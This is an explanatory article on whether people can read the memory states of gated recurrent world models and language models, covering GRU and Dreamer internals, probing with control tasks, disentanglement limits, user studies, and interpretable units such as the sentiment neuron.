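# Can people read the memory of gated recurrent world models?

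## What is the memory of a gated recurrent world model?

A world model learns to predict future observations and rewards from past observations and actions. An agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot controller, can use one to try out actions without carrying them out. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a control system described by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which an extra module learned to predict future inputs from earlier inputs and actions.

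Many world models are recurrent, meaning they carry a vector of numbers from one time step to the next. This vector is the model's memory state, or hidden state. In gated models, learned values between 0 and 1, called gates, set how much of each number is overwritten at each step. The vector holds a few hundred to several thousand unlabelled numbers, and researchers have tried for about a decade to find out whether a person can tell what such numbers represent.

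Suppose an agent moves through a grid of rooms and sees only the few squares in front of it. At step 3 it picks up a key, which disappears from view, and nothing on the screen shows what the agent is carrying. At step 6 the agent stands before a locked door. The image at step 6 is the same with or without the key, but the correct prediction differs because the door opens only if the agent has the key. An environment is partially observable when the current observation leaves out something that affects what happens next. What it leaves out is called a hidden factor, which in this example is whether the agent picked up the key.

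Whether a factor is hidden depends on what the agent observes. In the Minecraft task used to test DreamerV3 in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), each observation includes a count of every item in the inventory and the highest count so far in the episode, so a key in that inventory would not be a hidden factor. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) trained its predecessor, DreamerV2, on Atari games in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*. DreamerV2 receives one frame at a time instead of the usual stack of recent frames. One frame shows where a ball is but not which way it is travelling, so the ball's direction has to come from memory.

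*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) describes the general problem as a partially observable Markov decision process. The environment has a state, and each next state depends on the current one and the agent's action. The observation and reward depend on the state, but the agent never receives the state directly. In one of the paper's test tasks, a cart balances a pole in front of a fixed camera. The cart can roll out of view, so the model has to keep track of it when it isn't in the image.

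An ideal memory for such a problem would hold the belief state, which is the probability distribution over hidden factors given everything observed so far. If the agent reached for the key in poor light, the belief state might put 0.8 on "has the key" and 0.2 on "missed it". *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) restates the standard result that, with an exact belief state and a known model of the environment, one can predict future observations and compute the best attainable value for any reward that depends on the hidden state. Recurrent world models approximate the belief state. The result doesn't require the approximation to be a table of probabilities, and it is generally a list of unlabelled decimals.

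### How a gate keeps or overwrites a number

The simplest recurrent network has no gates. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, write its update as

hₜ = g(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁)

where hₜ is the memory state at step t, xₜ is the input, W and U are matrices of learned weights, and g is a squashing function such as tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Every step computes the whole vector afresh. To hold "key in hand" for fifty steps, the network has to reproduce the relevant numbers fifty times over. Training such a network is hard too, because the error signal that would connect a door at step 50 with a key at step 3 passes back through every step in between and usually shrinks towards nothing on the way.

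Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, proposed the unit that most of the world models below use, the gated recurrent unit or GRU. Its update takes four lines:

uₜ = σ(Wᵤ xₜ + Uᵤ hₜ₋₁)

rₜ = σ(Wᵣ xₜ + Uᵣ hₜ₋₁)

h̃ₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U(rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁))

hₜ = (1 − uₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + uₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so each memory dimension has its own gates.

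- uₜ is the update gate. Near 0, the old number stays; near 1, a new number replaces it.
- rₜ is the reset gate. It sets how much of the old memory enters the calculation of the new number. Near 0, the calculation ignores the past and uses only the input.
- h̃ₜ is the candidate, the new number on offer.
- The last line blends the old number and the candidate in the proportion that the update gate gives.

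(Chung and colleagues write z for the update gate. The letter u avoids a clash with the z of the Dreamer papers, which is something else entirely. Cho and colleagues also defined the gate the other way round, with values near 1 meaning "keep", so a statement that a gate is "open" needs checking against the equation.)

If one memory dimension is 0.9 after the agent picks up the key, an update gate of 0.02 and a candidate of 0 make the next value 0.98 × 0.9, or 0.882. After fifty such steps, about 36% of the original value remains. With a gate of 0.001, about 95% remains. Because the function σ never reaches exactly 0, an ordinary gate always lets in a little of the candidate, though some later designs use gates that close fully. A GRU can also preserve a number with its gate wide open if the candidate equals the old value at every step, so a long-lived number in memory doesn't prove that the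 gate stayed shut.

The blend also helps with training, because the old value passes through by addition, which gives the error signal a shortcut across many time steps. Chung and colleagues compared gated and ungated networks of roughly equal size on music and raw speech. On one of the two speech collections, the ungated network had a test error of 7.62 (an average negative log-probability, where lower is better), against 0.88 for the GRU. On music, the networks had similar test errors, and the ungated network had the lowest on one collection of tunes.

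The older long short-term memory network (LSTM) has two vectors, a cell and an output, where the GRU has one. One gate fades the cell's contents, a second adds to them, and a third scales them to produce the output. An LSTM can therefore store a fact in its cell that is absent from its output, whereas a GRU exposes its whole state at every step.

### The two parts of Dreamer's state

A world model needs more than a gated memory, because the future is often uncertain. If the key may or may not lie behind the next corner, a purely deterministic update can predict only a single future. Hafner and colleagues answered this in 2018 with the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), first for an agent called PlaNet and then for the Dreamer agents that followed. The RSSM divides the model's state in two. In the notation of the later Dreamer papers:

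hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)

ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)

The first line gives the deterministic memory h. The function f is a GRU that takes the previous memory, the previous stochastic state z and the previous action a. In the second line, an encoder uses the memory and the current image xₜ to produce a probability distribution, and the model draws zₜ from it. In the third line, the model predicts zₜ from the memory alone. Other networks use h and z to reconstruct the image, predict the reward and predict whether the episode continues.

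The guess ẑ lets the model run without new observations. Starting from a real moment, the model feeds its own guesses back into the first line and produces a chain of imagined states, 15 steps long in DreamerV2. The part of the agent that chooses actions trains on these chains, and its only input is the current pair of h and z. For the agent to walk to the door because it has the key, that pair must contain the information that it has the key.

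Information about the key can reach h₆ by only a few routes. The image at step 3 affects z₃, z₃ and the action "pick up" feed into h₄, and the GRU carries the information forward to h₅ and then h₆. Hafner and colleagues deliberately left out a direct path from image to memory, so everything the model takes from an image passes through the sampled state. Likewise, z₄ affects z₅ only through h₅. So h carries information about the past, while z mainly describes the present. However, z₆ may well contain a trace of the key, because the encoder computes z from h as well as from the image. And h₆ already contains a forecast of what the agent is about to see.

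PlaNet's designers compared the full model on six control tasks with versions that had only the GRU or only the stochastic state. Both parts mattered on all six tasks. The deterministic GRU let the model retain information over many steps, but the agent failed to learn at all without the stochastic state. The designers suggest that the tasks are random from the agent's point of view, since it cannot see the full starting state.

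PlaNet and the first Dreamer drew z from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), which had 30 dimensions in PlaNet. Since DreamerV2, z has been a set of categorical variables (32 in that version), each of which takes one value from a fixed list. Hafner and colleagues made this change to improve performance. The categorical version scored higher than the Gaussian one on 42 of 55 Atari games, lower on 8 and about the same on 5. They did not know why, but one of their conjectures is that categories suit abrupt events, such as an item vanishing when the player collects it.

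The deterministic part stayed continuous and grew. PlaNet's GRU had 200 units. The GRU in the 200-million-parameter version of DreamerV3 has 8,192, divided into eight blocks that exchange information at every step.

Training also affects what this memory stores. DreamerV3's loss function trains the model to reconstruct the image, predict reward and episode end, and keep the guess from memory close to the encoder's distribution. No term encourages each number in the memory to stand for one fact. In DreamerV2, the image-reconstruction signal mattered more than the reward signal. Stopping the image signal from shaping the model lowered scores on 51 of 55 games, while stopping the reward signal lowered 22 scores and raised 15. A model that learns mostly by reconstructing images may leave out things that take up little of the image. DreamerV2 did poorly at Video Pinball, where the ball is a single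 pixel, and its designers suspect that reconstruction gave the model too little incentive to represent the ball. If z never encodes the ball, h can hardly store it, and even a perfect method of reading h would not find it.

### Two meanings of "discrete"

Papers often describe world models as having "discrete" latent codes, where a latent code is the values of an internal vector at a given moment. "Discrete" has two independent meanings here. A code is discrete in value if it can take only a finite number of values. It is discrete in time if it changes only at separate moments and stays constant in between, even if its values can be any real number. The table gives invented values for one entry of a code over the six steps of the key example.

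| Kind of code | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete in value only (classes 1 to 4) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Discrete in time only | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.862 | 0.862 | 0.862 |
| Discrete in both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Discrete in neither | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

A person can use the first row to collect every moment when the code was 4 and look for what those moments have in common, but can't tell from it that anything important happened after step 3. The second row clearly marks that moment, but a person can't tell from it what 0.862 means or whether 0.791 in another episode would mean the same. The third row is what most people imagine when they hear "discrete memory". An ordinary GRU produces something like the fourth row.

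Dreamer's z belongs in the first row. Its entries come from a finite list, but the model draws them again at every step, so they can change even when the situation stays the same. Dreamer's h belongs in the fourth row. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) classifies DreamerV1 as continuous and DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 as discrete. This classification is right for z but does not apply to h, which carries the information about the key to the door.

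### Gated memory in 2026

Some world models still use gated recurrence for memory, though it is no longer the only serious option. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) treats DreamerV3 as a representative model of its kind, and Kim calls the Dreamer family the canonical case of a recurrent belief state. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists several alternatives. TransDreamer and STORM replace the recurrent network with a transformer, and S4WM replaces it with a structured state-space model, another type of sequence model.

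The biggest departure is Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) built around a transformer in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. They argued that DreamerV3's architecture is fast and accurate in narrow environments but cannot fit complex real-world data. Dreamer 4 computes each new frame from stored representations of earlier frames, with no GRU and no single vector that summarises the past. Those representations are continuous, so it also drops the categorical z. Its main result is a Minecraft agent that obtains diamonds after learning only from recordings.

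A model of this type loses information differently from a GRU. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) plans with a 350-million-parameter model that follows the Dreamer 4 design and receives the current frame and at most the 24 before it. If the agent picked up a key thirty frames ago, the model has no record of it unless a later frame shows some sign of the key. A GRU has no such cut-off, although its record of the key may fade or be overwritten.

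Zhai, Zhang and Navab, in *Recurrent world model with tokenized latent states*, keep the recurrence but replace the single state vector with a set of tokens and add an attention mechanism with a memory. They report that their model suits complex tasks better than the RSSM on LIBERO, a set of robot benchmarks, but call the results preliminary.

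## What must be true before we can say a person reads a memory?

Machine-learning researchers have no agreed test of whether a person understands a network. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) observed that the usual evaluations relied on "you'll know it when you see it". For a memory state, six separate tests can replace that standard.

In this example, the agent from the grid of rooms has a world model with a memory of only four numbers, m₁ to m₄. The key is usually in a storeroom. A researcher notices in recorded episodes that m₁ is near 0.1 at first and near 0.8 once the agent has the key. The researcher's only description of the memory is that m₁ above 0.5 means "key held". All the results in the table are invented.

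| Test | What must be true | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | A rule recovers the fact from the memory in new episodes | Pass: the rule is right at 190 of 200 moments |
| One-to-one | One code means one thing, and one thing has one code | Fail: m₁ is also 0.8 when the agent carries a lamp, and 0.1 when it found a key elsewhere |
| Change | The code changes when the fact changes | Fail: the agent drops the key and m₁ stays at 0.8 |
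| Coverage | The description accounts for most of the memory | Fail: it accounts for one eighth |
| Use | The network uses the code as described | Fail: with m₁ set to 0.1, the model still predicts that the door will open |
| Prediction | People with the description predict the network better than people without it | Fail: both groups are right in 31 of 50 new cases |

m₁ actually records whether the agent has been in the storeroom. In the recordings, the agent nearly always left the storeroom with the key, so having been there and having the key coincided 95% of the time. In six of the ten errors, the agent left with a lamp instead, and in the other four it found a key in another room.

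More recordings of the same kind would do little to expose the mistake. For the change test, the researcher has to stage episodes in which the agent drops the key and little else differs. The change must also affect the model's input, because no memory could register a key that disappeared from the simulator's inventory without altering that input.

Coverage is the share of the memory's contribution to prediction that a description accounts for. Suppose the model's error in predicting the next image is 2 with its full memory, and 10 with all four memory numbers frozen at their averages. The researcher then keeps only what the description mentions, by rounding m₁ to 0.1 or 0.8 and freezing the rest, and the error is 9. The description accounts for (10 − 9)/(10 − 2), or one eighth, of what the memory contributes. Counting would give a quarter, since the description covers one number in four.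 Counting also misleads in real networks. *DRLViz* (2019) reports that a game-playing agent survived 494 steps on average with only the more active half of its 512 memory numbers, against 504 with all of them.

To test whether the model uses m₁, the researcher overwrites it while the agent stands at the door with the key. Deliberately changing an internal value like this is called an intervention. If the model relied on m₁ for information about the key, the predicted chance of the door opening would fall sharply. It falls only from 0.94 to 0.93, because the model stores a second record of the key in m₂ and m₄ together and bases its door prediction on that.

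A memory can pass some of these tests and fail others, in almost any combination. A network might rely on m₁ at the door exactly as described and still set it to 0.8 for a lamp. A description might pass every test except prediction because, at four thousand lines, it is too long for anyone to use. But shortening a description can make it do worse on the one-to-one test. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, studied finite-state machines extracted from recurrent game-playing networks and found that shrinking a machine to its minimum size can merge states that mean different things.

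### Why a probe's success is weak evidence

The decoding test usually uses a probe, a small model trained to predict a known fact from a network's internal vector. The researcher collects memory vectors with the correct answers, trains the probe on some and scores it on the rest.

A high score may come more from the probe than from the memory. Suppose a memory stores the agent's whole route and every action it took, but has no separate record of keys. A probe with enough layers can learn that "pick up" on a certain square of the storeroom yields a key. It will then correctly report that the agent has the key, although the world model never computed this. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a vector preserves everything about the input, a strong enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it.

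Their remedy is to give the probe a second task that only the probe itself could learn. They worked with ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector, and with probes that predict the word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might get tag 17 in every sentence. Knowledge of grammar is no help here, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. The measure they propose is

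selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes have about the same accuracy on the real task. The control task shows that the large one can memorise nearly anything, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is poor evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units restored much of the selectivity while barely reducing accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, was then the most popular way to constrain probes, but it did not reliably help.

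Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to tell words apart.

An agent's memory contains no words, but a researcher can adapt the idea by giving each square of the grid a random yes-or-no label and having the probe predict the label of the agent's current square. The researcher also needs a separate control for time, because an agent is more likely to hold the key late in an episode, so a probe that reads only the number of elapsed steps will beat chance at predicting whether the agent has the key.

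*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will recover the answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. One control therefore shuffles the true labels among states from the same position. The probes beat that control by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a ranking score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The equivalent control in the key example is to shuffle the "key held" labels among all moments at step 40.

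Control tasks assume that a vector cannot already contain the information needed for a random task, which is not always true. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which questions this assumption, tested a probe that reached 74.48% on a random-tag task, only about 20 points below its score on real parts of speech. By that gap, called selectivity, it was the worst probe in the comparison, but the paper's other checks pointed the opposite way. A random tag depends only on which word is present, and a language model's vectors usually contain that information. Low selectivity can therefore reflect what is in the vector as well as the strength of the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probing.

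Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that information can be decoded from the memory. In the four-number example, the simplest possible probe, a threshold on m₁, was correct 95% of the time but still gave the wrong meaning for m₁.

### Why training alone does not give one number per fact

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that training a model on observations alone, however well, cannot guarantee that it will store each fact as a separate number. Researchers call a code that does so disentangled, and call the facts that generate the observations factors.

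Two factors are enough to see why. Let a be the agent's distance from the door and b the brightness of the room, scaled so that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, independently of the other. One model stores a and b. Another stores

a′ = (a + b)/√2 and b′ = (a − b)/√2

The pair (a′, b′) has the same distribution as (a, b), and the second model's image generator can undo the mixing before drawing. Both models therefore produce the same images with the same probabilities. A researcher could not work out which model produced a set of images, however large the set, even though each number in the second model mixes distance with brightness.

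The theorem extends this to any two or more independent factors z with a density p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d). Infinitely many invertible functions f give f(z) the same distribution as z while ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ is nonzero almost everywhere for every i and j, so every new number depends on every original factor. For bell curves a rotation is enough, but for other distributions f also has to bend the space. The factors are therefore not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data could not determine which numbers are the original factors.

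A proof about all possible models doesn't rule out methods that work in practice, so Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models. They used six methods designed to separate factors, seven image collections with known factors, six strengths for each method and 50 random seeds. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. They found no way to tell a good run from a bad one without labels. When they used the settings that scored best on one image collection to train on another, the resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen one in 59.3% of trials.

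The scores in that study also correspond to the two halves of the one-to-one test. Modularity measures whether each number depends on at most one factor. For each factor, the mutual information gap compares the most informative number with the second most informative, so a large gap means that one number holds most of the code's information about that factor. Modularity was the only one of the six scores that did not generally rise and fall with the others. A code can do well on one half of the test and badly on the other. The longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that what counts as disentangled sometimes differs between measures.

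Extra assumptions about the model and the data can rule out the mixed codes. Locatello and colleagues name three promising sources:

- Interaction. If the agent can pick up the key and put it down again, it produces observations in which one factor changes on purpose.
- Grouping. If someone marks pairs of scenes that share a factor, such as two scenes with the same lighting, training can require part of the code to match within each pair.
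- Order in time. Factors that change in different ways over time leave different patterns in a sequence. Locatello and colleagues found this setting particularly interesting because earlier work on separating mixed signals had proved that factors can be recovered from time series under certain conditions.

A recurrent world model receives ordered observations and actions, so the theorem does not directly apply to it. A GRU also gates each number in its memory separately, and rotating that memory would not in general give another GRU. These features favour some codes over others, but those codes need not have one number for each fact a person would name.

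### Building physical meaning in

The most direct extra assumption is a label. Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, propose using labels and other physical knowledge to give the latent code a meaning from the start. They define their goal with an equation. Let z be the latent code, dyn the model's rule for advancing it by one step, and v a function that translates the code into physical quantities such as position and speed. The model is physically interpretable if

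v(dyn(z)) = dyn_phys(v(z)) for every z

where dyn_phys is the true physics. A person can let the model advance one step and then translate, or translate first and apply the laws of motion, and must get the same answer either way. The four principles are meant to bring a model closer to this:

- Divide the code by function, for example into the agent's own motion, its relation to others, and the remaining scenery.
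- Make the code respond to changes in the image as a person would expect. If the lander moves left, its position numbers should shift, and if the scene gets brighter they should stay put.
- Train with every kind of supervision available, from exact labels to rough intervals and the expectation that objects move smoothly.
- Split the generated image into parts with a separate generator for each, so that engineers can verify the generators one at a time.

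Peper and colleagues tested the principles on two simple simulated tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, with an LSTM that predicts how a code of 64 numbers changes. Labels fixed the meaning of the first few numbers. Dividing the encoder reduced errors in long-range forecasts of the physical state, and weak supervision reduced them at every range. The rule about shifting the code helped on Lunar Lander but had less effect on Cart Pole. Splitting the image generator removed 28% of its parameters on Cart Pole and left the images about as similar to the originals as before. On Lunar Lander it removed 78%, but a standard similarity score fell from 0.87 to 0.63.

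The equation amounts to a strict change test, because the code has to follow the physics at every step. But it does not limit how complicated v may be, so it has the same problem as the strong probe, since v could perform the computation that a reader credits to the code. Someone must also list the relevant quantities beforehand, which is easy for a cart and a pole, whose state is four numbers. If the designer did not think of the key, it would have no label, and any record of it would end up among the unlabelled numbers.

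### Tests with people

None of these measures involves a person. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation. In the most demanding, real users do a real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. In the next, people do a simplified task. The least demanding involves no people and scores a stand-in for understanding, such as how few features a model uses. They consider a stand-in most appropriate once experiments with people have validated it. Having few memory states or a memory that rarely changes would be such a stand-in.

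For simplified tasks, they suggest three designs. In a forced choice, people see two explanations and pick the better one. In forward simulation, they get an explanation and an input and predict the network's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would have to change to produce a different one. The prediction test is a forward simulation with a comparison group. A forced choice could not replace it, because people might well prefer "m₁ means key held" for its neatness.

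Few studies have shown people descriptions of recurrent memory. *LSTMVis* (2016), an early tool for exploring hidden states, offered case studies and user feedback. *DeepSeer*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), comes closest to a controlled test. Their tool groups the 256-number memory states of a GRU into 40 clusters, links the clusters in a diagram and labels each with the words and phrases that most often lead to it. On three language tasks, this simplified version of the network gave the same prediction as the original on 99%, 97% and 85% of test cases.

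Wang and colleagues recruited 28 graduate students to spend about an hour each with one of two GRUs that classified questions or news articles. Some used DeepSeer, and the others used LIME, a popular tool that scores the importance of each input word without looking inside the network. The DeepSeer users described the network's behaviour more fully and were more often right about why it had misclassified a text. However, they also had lists of influential phrases that the LIME users lacked, so the memory diagram may not explain all of the difference. The study did not test whether students could predict the networks' outputs, and it did not include world models.

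Only three people, all specialists, evaluated DRLViz, a tool that displays an agent's memory, and one of them had built the agent. Each spent about an hour, including a discussion, examining the 128 numbers in the GRU of an agent that collected items in a first-person game. One specialist found a number that switched when green armour came into view and read it as "has seen the green armour". That reading failed in other episodes, and the specialist concluded that the number encoded both whether the agent had seen any armour and whether it had collected the green one. This number in a real GRU therefore did not correspond one-to-one with a single fact, which the specialist discovered only by checking new episodes. DRLViz treats such readings as hypotheses for later statistical tests.

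In the best human result with a recurrent world model, people judged why an agent had failed without needing to read the model's memory. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, randomly assigned 70 people to two groups and showed them an agent based on DreamerV3 failing to make coffee in a simple game. Someone had moved, blocked or removed an object, and participants had to pick the cause from 16 combinations. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots. One group also saw generated pictures of what the agent would have needed to see to act correctly. That group was right 64.86% of the time, against 26.52% for the other. The pictures showed people what the agent expected, but not which numbers in its memory represented that expectation.

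*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) offers a usable design for testing whether people can read a memory. In that study, 147 people saw a summary of what an agent did in some situations and predicted its actions in others. A version for memory would show two groups the same episodes, give only one group a list of codes and their meanings, and ask both what the world model will predict next. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on a recurrent world model.

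## What can be read from the memory of an ordinary LSTM or GRU?

Researchers have found single numbers in the memory of ordinary recurrent networks that track something a person can name, such as whether the current text is inside quotation marks. Most of these networks are language models, which read text one character or word at a time and predict the next from a memory of earlier ones, so they resemble world models without actions. Text makes such numbers easier to find, because a researcher can print the input and colour each character by the value of one number.

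### Cells that track quotes and line length

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs, GRUs and ungated recurrent networks to predict the next character in Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and in the source code of the Linux kernel (about 6.2 million). Their single-layer LSTMs had between 64 and 512 cells, where a cell is one entry of the LSTM's cell vector.

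In text coloured this way, Karpathy and colleagues found a cell whose value started high on each line and fell with every character until the line ended. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks, inside comments or inside the brackets after an "if". Another rose as code became more deeply indented. One cell tracked a quotation for about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back through only 100. They suggest that such cells first learn from short quotations and then also work on longer ones.

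The networks clearly used long-range information of this kind. A line break comes about every 70 characters in the novel, and the LSTM predicted line breaks much better than a model that was given only the previous 20 characters. It had a similar advantage in predicting brackets in the Linux code. But Karpathy and colleagues did not change any cell's value, so the comparison doesn't show whether the line-length cell caused the better line-break predictions.

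They also measured how often each gate was below 0.1 or above 0.9. Several LSTM cells had forget gates, which control how much of the old contents a cell keeps, above 0.9 almost all the time, so these cells kept their contents for very long periods. In the first layer of a three-layer GRU, update gates were rarely below 0.1, which suggests that this layer hardly used its previous state. People can use gate statistics like these to decide where to look for old facts before they know what the facts are.

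The paper gives no figure for how common readable cells are. Karpathy informally estimated that about 5% of cells had learned something interesting and interpretable, while a large portion did nothing he could interpret.

*LSTMVis* makes this kind of search faster. The user marks a stretch of text, such as the words inside a bracket, and the tool finds the cells whose activation stays above a chosen threshold throughout it. It then retrieves other passages in which those cells are active together. If the text has annotations, such as parts of speech or depth of nesting, the user can compare them across the retrieved passages to see what the passages have in common. The case studies cover nesting, phrase structure and chords in music.

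Because the tool matches groups of cells, it can find a pattern that no single cell follows. But retrieval covers only half of the one-to-one test, since it only finds passages where the cells are active. The user must separately look for brackets where the cells are inactive.

### The problem of choosing cells after the fact

The main objection to these findings is that researchers looked through many cells, showed the most striking ones and chose their descriptions after seeing them. Suppose a network has 1,000 cells and a researcher can think of 200 facts about a text, which makes 200,000 possible pairings of a cell with a fact. If one unrelated pairing in a thousand looks convincing by chance on a page of coloured text, the researcher will find about 200 convincing pairings even if no cell tracks any of those facts.

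New text can expose most of these coincidences. It can't make the chosen cells representative, though. Ten real quote and bracket cells would tell us little about the rest of the memory. A fair estimate would need something like the following procedure:

1. Draw 100 cells at random before looking at any of them, and keep the ones that seem to do nothing.
2. Ask one person to describe each cell from one set of texts, with "no description" as an allowed answer.
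3. Ask a second person, who sees only the description, to predict when the cell will be active in new texts. Some of these texts should separate the fact from its usual companions, for example by using quotation marks for the title of a poem instead of speech.
4. Do the same for random mixtures of cells. If the mixtures are just as readable, individual cells have no special status.
5. Repeat the procedure on networks trained from different random seeds.

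If five of the 100 cells passed, the true share could still be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. That share also wouldn't measure how much of the network's computation depends on the readable cells, which could be a lot or very little.

### The sentiment neuron

A labelled dataset can replace some of this judgement by eye. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units only to predict the next byte of text in more than 82 million Amazon product reviews.

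They then ran film reviews through the network and trained a linear classifier on its final cell values to predict whether each review was positive or negative. The classifier had an L1 penalty, which pushes most of its weights to zero. One unit stood out among those that contributed most. On IMDB film reviews, a threshold on that unit alone was right 92.30% of the time, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

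An accuracy that high on test reviews is very unlikely to be luck, even after a search through thousands of units. The threshold is also about as weak as a probe can be, which removes most of the worry that led Hewitt and Liang to propose control tasks. The small gap doesn't support Radford and colleagues' conclusion that this one unit held almost all the network's information about sentiment, because the other 4,095 units could contain the same information. A better test would be to train a classifier on those units alone.

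Radford and colleagues also held the unit at 1 or −1 while the network wrote new reviews, and the text came out positive or negative accordingly. Some of the negative reviews still contained positive sentences, so the unit strongly influenced the tone but didn't fully control it.

"The sentiment of the review" may also be too broad a description of what the unit holds. Its value rises and falls during a review, and Radford and colleagues describe it as a running estimate of local sentiment. They suspect that the network relies mostly on the last few sentences of a long document. If a review praises a film for ten paragraphs and then complains for one, the unit's final value might be better read as the tone of the recent text.

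### Two units for singular and plural

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) tested every unit in an LSTM instead of choosing cells by eye. They measured how each unit affected the network's use of one fact, whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The LSTM had two layers of 650 units and had learned to predict the next word of Wikipedia text.

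In "the boys near the car greet the guy", the network has to keep the information that "boys" is plural past the word "car" to give "greet" a higher probability than "greets". Lakretz and colleagues generated 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. They counted how often the network gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score about 50%. Then they repeated the test 1,300 times, each time with a different unit held at zero. Removing part of a network this way is called ablation.

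Two units stood out. The table gives the percentage of correct choices when one other noun comes between the subject and the verb. A dash means that accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Subject | Other noun | Full network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Singular | 99.2 | – | – |
| Singular | Plural | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| Plural | Singular | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
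| Plural | Plural | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |

Removing unit 776 hurt accuracy only on sentences with plural subjects, and removing unit 988 hurt it only on sentences with singular ones. Removing any other single unit did not consistently lower accuracy on the harder sentences to around chance. The main findings held when the researchers trained the same kind of network from other random seeds.

Carefully built sentences helped reveal the singular unit. On a mixed collection of real sentences, removing the plural unit cut accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing the singular unit had no comparable effect, so a researcher who tested only real sentences could have missed the singular unit.

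People can also interpret the gates of the two units. When the relevant subject arrives, the input gate opens and the unit stores the subject's number. The input gate then closes and the forget gate stays near 1, which protects the stored value until the verb. Another unit, 1150, helps control these gates. It stays active from subject to verb, even when another clause comes between them, and drops straight afterwards. It has exceptionally strong positive connections to the forget gates of the two number units and exceptionally strong negative connections to their input gates, so while active it pushes both units to keep their stored values and block new input.

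This is the most detailed reading of an ordinary gated memory described here, but it covers only part of how the network handles grammatical number. In simple sentences such as "the boy greets the guy", removing any one unit made little difference. To find out why, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear probe on all the units except 776 and 988, the two number units. The probe could read the subject's number for a few words, but its output reversed at a second noun with a different number, because the remaining units had switched to the number of the latest noun. Ten of these units had output connections much like those of the two number units, and removing all ten did harm the network's performance on the simple sentences.

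The two kinds of unit can hold different grammatical numbers. Lakretz and colleagues found that units 776 and 988 almost always held the subject's correct number, even when the network produced the wrong verb. In those cases, someone reading only these two units would correctly report the subject's number but wrongly predict the network's verb.

A researcher could use the same method to find where the memory records the key from the grid of rooms. While the agent stands at the door, the researcher would hold each memory number at zero in turn and record how far the predicted chance of the door opening falls. If the memory holds two records of the key, and either is enough for the prediction, the chance would not fall in any of these tests. The researcher would then have to remove groups of numbers, as Lakretz and colleagues did for the simple sentences.

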